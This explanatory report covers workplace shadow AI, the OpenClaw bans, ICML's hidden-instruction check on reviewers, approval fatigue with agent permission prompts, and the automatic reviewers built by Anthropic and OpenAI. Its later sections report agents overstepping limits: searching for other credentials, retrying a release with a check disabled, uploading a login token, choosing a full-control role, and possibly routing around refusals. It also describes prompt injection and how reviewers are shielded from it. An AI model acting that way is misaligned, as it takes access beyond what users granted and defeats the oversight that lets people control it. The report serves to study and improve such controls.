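Most figures in news reports about shadow AI come from companies that sell approved AI tools or security products. The best-known British figure is from an October 2025 poll of 2,003 employees. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and 51% still did so every week. Microsoft sells employers an approved alternative, its Copilot assistant.

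According to the same announcement, AI saves British employees about 12 billion hours a year. Spread over the roughly 34 million people in work in the UK, that is about seven hours a week each, even counting non-users. A year earlier, Danish chatbot users reported saving 2.8% of their working time, or about one hour a week. The tools improved in between, but a gap this large suggests that some of the British estimates were too high.

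*Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports a much lower rate, with 27% of government professionals having used AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned. Its publisher, Thomson Reuters, also sells AI tools to professionals. The difference between 27% and 71% may reflect the sector, the country or the wording of the question. Microsoft's 71%, unlike its 51%, includes people who tried a chatbot once in 2023.

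"Unapproved" also covers much more than "banned". A tool can be unapproved because the employer rejected it, because a request is still pending, or because nobody at the company has considered it. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of how people see their privacy when they use ChatGPT for work, compared 103 participants whose organisations had a policy on it with 121 whose organisations had none, so more than half had no rule to break. A policy might also fall well short of a ban. The questionnaire lists rules that limit ChatGPT to certain departments, require training first, or allow only documents below a given level of confidentiality.

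*Tackling Shadow AI*, a TechRadar column by an executive of the cloud storage company Box, puts the share of workers worldwide who use unapproved AI tools at 55%, and the share who use tools their organisation has banned outright at 40%. If that is right, many people ignore bans. But the figures don't show what effect the bans had, since that depends on how many people would have used the tools without them.

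A ban can reduce the use of AI while increasing the measured rate of shadow AI. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 employees use an approved chatbot, and a survey finds no shadow AI. If the company then bans the chatbot, and 50 people stop using it while 30 carry on, use falls by more than 60%, but the next survey would show shadow AI at 30%. Another company could bring its rate down to zero by approving every AI tool its staff already use, without making any of them safer.

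Measuring the effect of a ban would require surveying the same employees about their use of AI tools before and after it, and surveying similar employees at a company without a ban. Employees under the ban would also have to answer honestly about whether they still used the tools after being told to stop.

### The British advice on shadow AI

The NCSC published a blog post, *The hidden risks of shadow AI*, on 7 September 2026. Its advice largely follows the NCSC's 2023 guidance on shadow IT. Heaton (2026), in *Your policy is why they went around you*, compares shadow AI to staff signing up for file-sharing accounts a decade ago.

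Organisations should aim to reduce shadow AI but not expect to eliminate it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. Staff take up new services faster than their employers can assess them. David Chismon, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer for architecture, said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". He recommended open discussion of the tools staff want and clear limits on how to use them securely.

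The centre cites Microsoft's 71% as a sign that the practice is widespread, so on this point the government's advice relies on a vendor's poll. Its main argument would hold even if the figure were much lower. Although an employer can't block every tool, blocking the few most popular chatbots might stop a good deal of casual use, much as browser warnings turn many people back. But the remaining users might move to obscure services that protect their data less well, which would raise *r*, the relative harm of each hidden use. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

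The centre also distinguishes the risks of chatbots from those of agents. A consumer chatbot service may store what an employee types or use it to improve the service. An agent can do more damage because it acts with the employee's own access. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the agent can gain the data, services and privileges it was authorised to use. An employee who is careful about what to paste into a chatbot might not think about everything an agent can access.

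### The OpenClaw bans

Several companies faced this problem in early 2026, when an open-source agent called OpenClaw became popular. People could install it themselves and let it control their computers with little direction. It was previously called Clawdbot and MoltBot.

In January, Jason Grad sent the 20 employees of the start-up he runs a message calling the AI agent OpenClaw "unvetted and high-risk for our environment". He told them to keep it off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. A manager at Meta told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Both examples come from a *WIRED* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*.

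Many headlines reported the second account as a ban by Meta. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-written summary in its database of AI incidents, does the same. But according to *WIRED*, what the manager said applied only to his own team. Some South Korean companies do seem to have banned OpenClaw company-wide. Another summary in the database, *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), names the internet companies Naver and Kakao and the marketplace operator Danggeun.

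The companies had specific reasons to worry about OpenClaw. The OECD's database lists flaws that could let an outsider bypass the agent's login, or let an attacker plant text in its logs that the agent might mistake for instructions. Someone who installed OpenClaw on a work laptop could therefore give a stranger access to the company's email and code, even if they used it carefully.

Some firms soon allowed the agent under restrictions. Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears* reports that one firm, Valere, set aside 60 days to investigate whether it could be made safe. Another firm provided a separate machine for it, and a third, Massive, tried it on isolated machines in the cloud. Curious employees could then try the agent on a machine with nothing valuable on it, which would limit the damage if something went wrong.

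None of these companies has published figures on how many employees obeyed, so we don't know whether the bans worked. But Grad's rule was easier to enforce than a ban on chatbots. He did not forbid his staff to use OpenClaw at home on their own computers, where it could do the company little harm if they kept it away from work accounts. A company that manages its laptops can check which programs are installed on them and can usually limit which outside programs connect to work accounts. A small start-up may do neither, and then the rule depends on employees' honesty. The Meta manager's threat of dismissal adds a deterrent, but it also gives anyone who has already installed the agent a strong reason to hide it.

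### Hidden instructions at a machine-learning conference

A rule on AI use can be partly enforceable even if it looks unenforceable. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, relies on thousands of researchers to review submitted papers. They work on their own computers, so the organisers can't see whether a reviewer asks a chatbot to write the review.

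For 2026, ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Policy A banned any use. Policy B let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish a review. Reviewers said which policy they preferred, and ICML assigned Policy A only to those who chose it or said either was fine. Some reviewers had less choice because, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist on Policy A for their own paper, and any author of such a paper who was also a reviewer had to be willing to follow Policy A.

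*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML checked compliance by hiding instructions in the papers. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They added hidden text to the PDF telling any AI model that read it to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a reviewer would hardly ever use both by accident. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

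The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each one, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. ICML put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. It deleted the 795 reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged.

ICML gave the heavier penalty to reviewers who had submitted papers of their own to the conference. It requires authors to supply a reviewer in return for having their paper considered, and 398 of the people it caught were reviewing under that requirement. It rejected the 497 papers whose authors had supplied these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions, regardless of quality. Papers in this field usually have several authors, so many people who had broken no rule probably had a paper rejected too.

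The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, including those under Policy B, so the rate among Policy A reviews must have been higher. The true number of violations was almost certainly higher too, because the method mainly catches people who give the PDF to a chatbot and copy the answer without changing much. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method is easy to get around and that the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, but it still caught hundreds of AI researchers.

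The check worked because ICML supplied the document that reviewers gave to the chatbot and received the text that came back, so it didn't need to see their computers. It also had leverage over reviewers because it decided whether their own papers could appear at the conference. An employer is in a similar position when staff summarise a company document with an outside chatbot and hand in the result, but not when they ask the chatbot for advice and don't share the answer. Hidden text will probably catch fewer people each time it is used, since anyone who has heard of it can remove it or rewrite the review.

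The case also shows that offering people an approved route does not stop all unapproved use. Reviewers who strongly preferred to use AI could do so under Policy B, yet 506 people who had accepted Policy A used it anyway. Some may have accepted Policy A only because a co-author's paper required it, and others may have run out of time. ICML says it is not judging their intentions or the quality of the reviews, so the number of violations does not show how much harm they did.

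ICML may be able to say more about harm later. According to its *LLM Policy*, it assigned reviewers to the two policies partly at random so that it could compare the results. Nobody has run this kind of experiment with employers. Reviewers who secretly used AI under Policy A will make the comparison less reliable, as VPN users did in Italy.

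## What do people do when an agent asks permission for every step?

An employer that allows AI agents must decide what they may do without a person's approval. Usually the agent has to ask first, at least before actions that could change or expose something. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while working. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents and found no way to stop ChatGPT's chat mode from asking about every action its permission settings covered.

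Approvals are much easier to track than employees' use of forbidden chatbots at home, because the maker of an agent can count every click on "approve", though not how many people read the request first. Most of the available counts come from Anthropic and describe Claude Code.

### How users avoid the prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier that year. Users may have grown more tired of the prompts, or the agent may have improved and given them less to refuse.

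Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work, and users reject 39% of those plans. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that people sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and that approving a plan lets them judge the overall strategy instead of each step.

Many users reduce the number of prompts by writing rules that allow some commands in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. These appear to be shares of all active users. If so, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one broad enough to let the agent do nearly anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

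At some point, 62% of users had turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% figure doesn't reflect this because it covers only the prompts that still appear.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to growing trust. But the study covered only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start.

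Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Some of the increase is almost automatic, because someone who approves each action can refuse it at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the difference as small, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

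The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic doesn't list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons, although a correction may sometimes prevent damage. A user who is watching is also unlikely to stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

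### Is 97% too high?

Anthropic may well be right that many users approve by reflex, but attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless.

Anthropic has not said what share of Claude Code's permission prompts are for dangerous actions. In its February study, about 0.8% of the agent actions sampled from its public API (the service other companies' software uses to access its models) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Irreversible actions are not necessarily dangerous, but the figure can serve as a rough substitute for illustration.

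Suppose 8 of the 1,000 prompts a user sees are dangerous. A user who reads every prompt and refuses only those 8 will approve 99.2%. The real users approved 97%, so they refused 30 in every 1,000. Some of those 30 must have been harmless commands that the users didn't want, but the approval rate can't show how many. All three invented users in the table also approve 97%.

| User | Dangerous prompts refused (of 8) | Harmless prompts refused (of 992) | Approval rate |
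|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every dangerous command | 8 | 22 | 97% |
| Catches one in eight | 1 | 29 | 97% |
| Catches none | 0 | 30 | 97% |

So few prompts are dangerous that catching all the dangerous ones instead of none would change the approval rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Refusals fell by 4 points, from 7% to 3%, so most of the drop must have involved harmless commands.

The contrast between prompts and plans has the same weakness. Users who reject 39% of plans are clearly reading at least some of them, but users also have more to object to in a plan. It might use the wrong software library or take on too much work, which are not safety problems. A study of whether people catch dangerous commands would have to identify which commands are dangerous and count only those.

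### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people would approve a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automatic reviewer.

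The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them caught, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The experiment measured how often testers let dangerous commands through, which the approval rate alone doesn't show. If ordinary users did as badly as these testers, they would let through about seven of the eight dangerous commands, like the second user in the earlier table.

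Having a person check whatever the reviewer allows would have raised the catch rate in this experiment only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the testers and the reviewer tended to overlook the same commands. A person who saw very few prompts might do better.

The testers also got worse over the session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, and 50 prompts is only a quarter of what the engineers in the opening example see in an afternoon. But fatigue can't explain why about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command while still fresh. Giving people fewer prompts might keep their refusal rate near 17%, which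 is still very poor.

The 13.6% may not apply directly to developers at work. No real code was at stake, and testers who knew the files belonged to a study may reasonably not have cared if the agent deleted them. Paid testers may also have wanted to finish quickly. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may just have been the ones who clicked fastest.

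The choice of commands probably favoured the reviewer, because they were "clearly dangerous" and could be spotted without knowing what the user wanted. Much real damage depends on the user's intention. A command to delete old branches of code, for example, does harm only if the user didn't mean those branches. Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved because the user's intention is often missing from anything a model can read. They also pointed out that none of the 21 products relied on a model alone to decide what was safe, but this soon became outdated when Anthropic announced in August that an automatic reviewer would be the default.

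The published results also leave out how many harmless commands each side refused, although a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. (On traffic from Anthropic's own staff, it wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of harmless actions.)

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because agents that run unattended for hours use more of what it sells. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, where it also told customers that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

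The effects these objections describe would have to be very large to reverse the result. Even if real stakes made people three times as vigilant, they would catch only 41%. They would have to be more than six times as vigilant to match the reviewer.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and developers may be more likely to approve by hand when they are working on a live database. The comparison also relied on an AI model to grade the harm and left out unflagged sessions.

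The software developer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely, but noted that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic acknowledges that for someone who really checks every action, switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression". The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

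### Would fewer prompts help?

People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions.

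This day was simulated too, so a lack of real stakes can't fully explain why Anthropic's testers caught so little. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts and had no other work to do. They should have refused more than a third of the prompts, and every prompt described in plain language what the assistant was about to do. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Even under these favourable conditions, 12 of the 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

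Yan also tested two ways to reduce the number of prompts. For a second group, a model approved 8 of the actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. This group blocked 54% of those 7. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. After adjustment for differences between actions, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on each action individually. Most of the difference came from actions that participants approved when asked. The size of the gap is uncertain because the groups were small and Yan recruited some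 of the third group separately, after the random assignment had ended.

A common proposal is to ask less often so that people pay more attention. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated this for an agent under attack, assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. In Yan's second group, 7 of the 10 remaining prompts mattered, and people still approved nearly half of those. But the day had only 18 actions, so people may not have been very tired of prompts to begin with.

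### What developers say they do

Two studies from late 2026 asked developers how they decide whether to approve an agent's requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could give more than one answer about how they handle requests.

| What respondents said | Share |
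|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

If nearly half of Anthropic's testers had read their prompts carefully, they should have caught far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The testers and the respondents were different people, which may explain part of the gap, but the respondents probably also overstated how carefully they read.

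About three-quarters of the developers said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly two-thirds said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, and it resembles the compliance budget. One interviewee said that careful checking defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing and just test whether the result worked.

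Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since the user may only be tired or facing a deadline. Their warning applies to the "don't ask again" button, which turns one hurried click into a permanent rule.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one of the seven types of action they were asked about without close review. The rate for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

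Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code is no substitute for reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Careless users may run into more problems, so the result doesn't show that warnings make people careless. But it gives little support to the idea that developers click through because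 nobody has told them about the danger. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures can injure people, also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action.

The researchers received 583 submissions and discarded 380, including duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and a few from self-identified bots. They were looking for a range of practices, not a representative sample, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for all developers.

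### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the checks fail. ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a nickname for bypass mode.) They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from sites where users report software faults. The reports covered 13 products, and more than half were about Claude Code or Codex. In 158 reports the harm had happened, and the rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness.

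The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its work. They attributed 80 cases partly to automatic approval, and in 31 cases the user had approved a request that did not make clear what would happen. Some cases had several causes. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, nobody could fully recover the data or secrets involved.

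The 80 cases are 28% of the total, but automatic approval may be common in the damage reports only because it is common everywhere. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and the February study found automatic approval in 20% to 40% of sessions, depending on experience. These figures come from different products and periods, so they can't show whether bypass mode is riskier than approving each step by hand. People also tend to post about spectacular losses but not small ones.

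### A command is not its effect

More attention would not solve the problem with the 31 uninformative approvals. Users care about what a shell command will do to their files, but most prompts show the text of the command, which often doesn't reveal that.

Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever setup.py contains. Similarly, if a project depends on a malicious package downloaded from the internet, the user sees an ordinary build command when the agent asks to build the project. The package's script can then read the user's login keys in the background.

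*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler case. A user asks the agent to remove old build files and compile the program again, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". A separate file in the project, the Makefile, determines what "clean" does, so the user can see the same prompt for different actions. In one project, "clean" deletes only the build files, which the next command recreates. In another, it deletes the source code and the whole history of changes, which a programmer would normally use to restore the code.

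Since the prompts are identical, someone who reads only the text has to treat both commands alike. If they refuse half of such requests, they will stop half of the harmful commands and also half of the harmless ones. To tell the commands apart, they would have to open the Makefile and any scripts it calls. If that takes one minute per request, 200 requests take more than three hours. A compiled program may be impossible to check by reading.

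The researchers tested automatic approval systems on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Under each of the six existing systems, harm occurred in at least 35% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers' own system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, then gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model objects, the system restores the earlier state. This reduced harm to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1% of the safe twins. The researchers wrote both the system and this version of the test. The approvers were programs, but a person reading the same text would lack the same information.

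Refusing a command has a similar limitation, because an agent can often get the same effect in another way. If a user refuses the usual command for deleting files, the agent may still be able to delete them with a short Python program. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of Codex's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or had got around the refusals.

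Approving actions separately can also miss their combined effect. In the simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?*, an agent could make small payments without asking, so an attacker could always avoid approval by splitting a large payment into small ones. This stopped working when the researchers also limited the total.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on a temporary layer over the user's files and showing the user all the changes at the end, before they become permanent. The user then makes one decision about a visible result instead of hundreds about commands. This works for file changes because the computer can keep the old version. But the computer can't undo the agent's reading of a password, so their system still stops to ask before the agent opens sensitive files. That prompt shows the file's name and whether the agent is trying to read or change it, whatever command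 the agent used.

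## How do AI labs govern the agents their own staff use?

Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic use the coding agents that their companies sell, and both companies keep records of what those agents do. The people who write the rules can therefore see unusually well how their colleagues behave under them. In 2026, OpenAI described how its staff got around permission prompts, and Anthropic described what its agents had done wrong. That year, both companies also began using an automatic reviewer for much of the approval work.

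### What OpenAI saw its staff do

By default, OpenAI's agent Codex can read files, edit one designated folder and run local commands inside its sandbox. It needs approval for anything else, including many ordinary network requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that these interruptions harm security because of how users respond to them. Some switch to full access, which removes the sandbox protecting their files from malicious programs. Others write allow rules that are far too broad. Others keep the prompts but approve commands they don't fully understand, because they lack the expertise or are tired of reviewing.

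In OpenAI's internal traffic, researchers found "a sizable minority of users" whose broad rules let Codex run every command beginning with the word "python" outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in "YOLO" mode.

These people had work to do, and the prompts interrupted it. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since they worked for the company that makes the agent.

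OpenAI had drawn the same lesson from a different tool, an AI model that checks code for faults. It let the model miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms because, it wrote, a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed". The model now checks every change that OpenAI's engineers propose to shared code. This is a useful second check, but it can't undo a command that has already deleted something.

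### The rules OpenAI's staff cannot change

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published parts of the configuration its own engineers work under. The managed settings, which staff cannot override, include a ban on full access.

The configuration also limits where Codex can connect. Codex can reach a list of expected sites, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and cannot reach blocked ones such as Pastebin, where anyone can post text publicly. Its web searches return only OpenAI's stored copies of pages. Engineers must log in through the company's own ChatGPT workspace, which puts their use of Codex under its controls and into its logs.

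Other settings give engineers less reason to get around the restrictions. OpenAI has written narrow rules that let Codex do common tasks without asking for approval, such as looking at a proposed code change or checking the state of a group of servers.

The logs record what the user asked for, which actions someone approved, what the commands returned and which connections the network policy blocked. When security software raises an alert about Codex, an AI model reads the relevant logs to work out what the user and the agent were trying to do, and the security team then reviews its analysis. Checking the logs for rule-breaking therefore takes much less work.

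The published settings don't show whether an engineer can still write a personal rule that allows all Python commands. Such a rule would leave a large gap, because the automatic reviewer only examines actions that would otherwise need approval. OpenAI's customer documentation, *Auto-review*, warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard" and recommends narrow ones. This is good advice, but it relies on the users who wrote the broad rules to follow it.

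OpenAI took a similar approach to agents that run continuously. Several companies banned OpenClaw, one such agent, but OpenAI described running others like it in a sandbox, with an automatic reviewer, logging and separate identities for the agents.

### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. Besides the deleted branches and the attempted change to a live database, it includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to an "overeager" agent that took initiative in ways the user had not intended, and gives further examples adapted from the log:

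- A user asked the agent to cancel a job. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else.
- An agent's login failed partway through a task, so it searched the computer's settings for other credentials it could use.
- A check failed before a software release, and the agent tried again with the check switched off.

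These are workarounds much like those of the employees who borrowed a colleague's login or disguised a file to get it past a filter. The agent was trying to finish the task and a control was in its way. But an agent can try many more workarounds in an afternoon than an employee can.

Users who were tired of approving Claude Code's actions had two alternatives, a sandbox and bypass mode, and Anthropic thought neither was good enough. The sandbox was safe, but users had to configure it for each new capability, and tasks that needed network access broke the isolation. Bypass mode needed no upkeep but gave no protection. Anthropic built auto mode for people who would otherwise choose bypass mode. It released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and to all users in July.

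At least one customer had started to build its own version of auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose colleagues hated the permission prompts. Nuro considered bypass mode too dangerous to allow, so he wrote a program that passed each action to a small AI model. The model approved the routine 90% and sent sensitive actions to a person for review. He dropped the project when auto mode came out.

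By August, auto mode was the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped there. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account.

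Auto mode reached customers within months. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November, except in the configuration for American health-privacy law, where sessions still started with manual approval.

A default is weaker than a requirement, because users can change it. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, that it was still building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections. It had already put a sandbox or an automatic reviewer on the most autonomous uses. OpenAI's published rules were stricter on this point, though its practice may have differed.

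### How an automatic reviewer decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without going through the reviewer. Actions permitted by narrow allow rules also skip the reviewer, but auto mode disables rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Anthropic admits that its list of these broad rules is bound to be incomplete. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the reviewer.

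The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't get the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Those might contain a *prompt injection*, which is text an attacker plants to make an AI model follow their instructions. As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks context it needs. If the agent wants to delete job "abc123", for example, the reviewer can't tell whether that name came from a search result or the agent made it up.

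The reviewer then compares the action with more than twenty rules, which cover irreversible deletion, sending internal data elsewhere, weakening security, and skipping checks on shared systems. A few exceptions apply, such as installing software the project already lists. The reviewer also considers whether the user authorised this particular action. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

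Auto mode's reviewer should refuse some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even when the user requests them. A user who wants to do that anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

OpenAI's reviewer, called Auto-review, works at the edge of the sandbox and gets more context. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It may approve a risky action if the user clearly asked for it.

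| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly those outside the sandbox |
| The agent's explanations | Withheld | Included, except for private reasoning |
| What the agent has read | Withheld | Included where relevant |
| Refusals before the agent has to stop | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

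After a refusal, both systems tell the agent why and instruct it to find a safer way instead of getting around the block. The agent might not follow this instruction, but another attempt that needs approval goes back to the reviewer, and the limits in the table stop an agent that keeps trying. In Claude Code, a person then takes over the approvals, or the session ends if nobody is there.

A Codex user who disagrees with the reviewer's refusal of an action can approve that exact action for one more attempt. The reviewer considers the approval but can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. A company can thus allow for the reviewer's mistakes without giving each engineer a permanent way around the review.

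### How often is it wrong?

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. A user approving each request by hand would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

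The sandbox made approval unnecessary for 93% of the actions. In its documentation, OpenAI therefore tells customers who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first.

The reviewer approved 99% of the requests it saw, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users. OpenAI measured the 99% rate on requests that its users had approved, so it shows that the reviewer seldom blocks requests that users approve, but it doesn't show that either the reviewer or the users were right to approve them.

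Anthropic's reviewer runs a quick filter on every agent action, then a slower check with more reasoning on whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested the reviewer on actions by its own staff's agents and on invented attempts to send data outside.

| Test by Anthropic | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
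| Invented attempts to send data outside missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If an engineer's agent takes 200 such actions in an afternoon, the quick filter alone would raise about 17 false alarms, while both stages together would raise fewer than one. Using both stages also means missing more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this because it wanted auto mode to replace bypass mode without bringing back the interruptions. A stricter reviewer might have caught more dangerous actions but protected fewer people, if its interruptions led engineers to return to bypass mode.

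Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an afternoon of 200 actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). If each refusal ended the session, users would soon stop using the agent, which is one reason the agent gets a chance to try something else.

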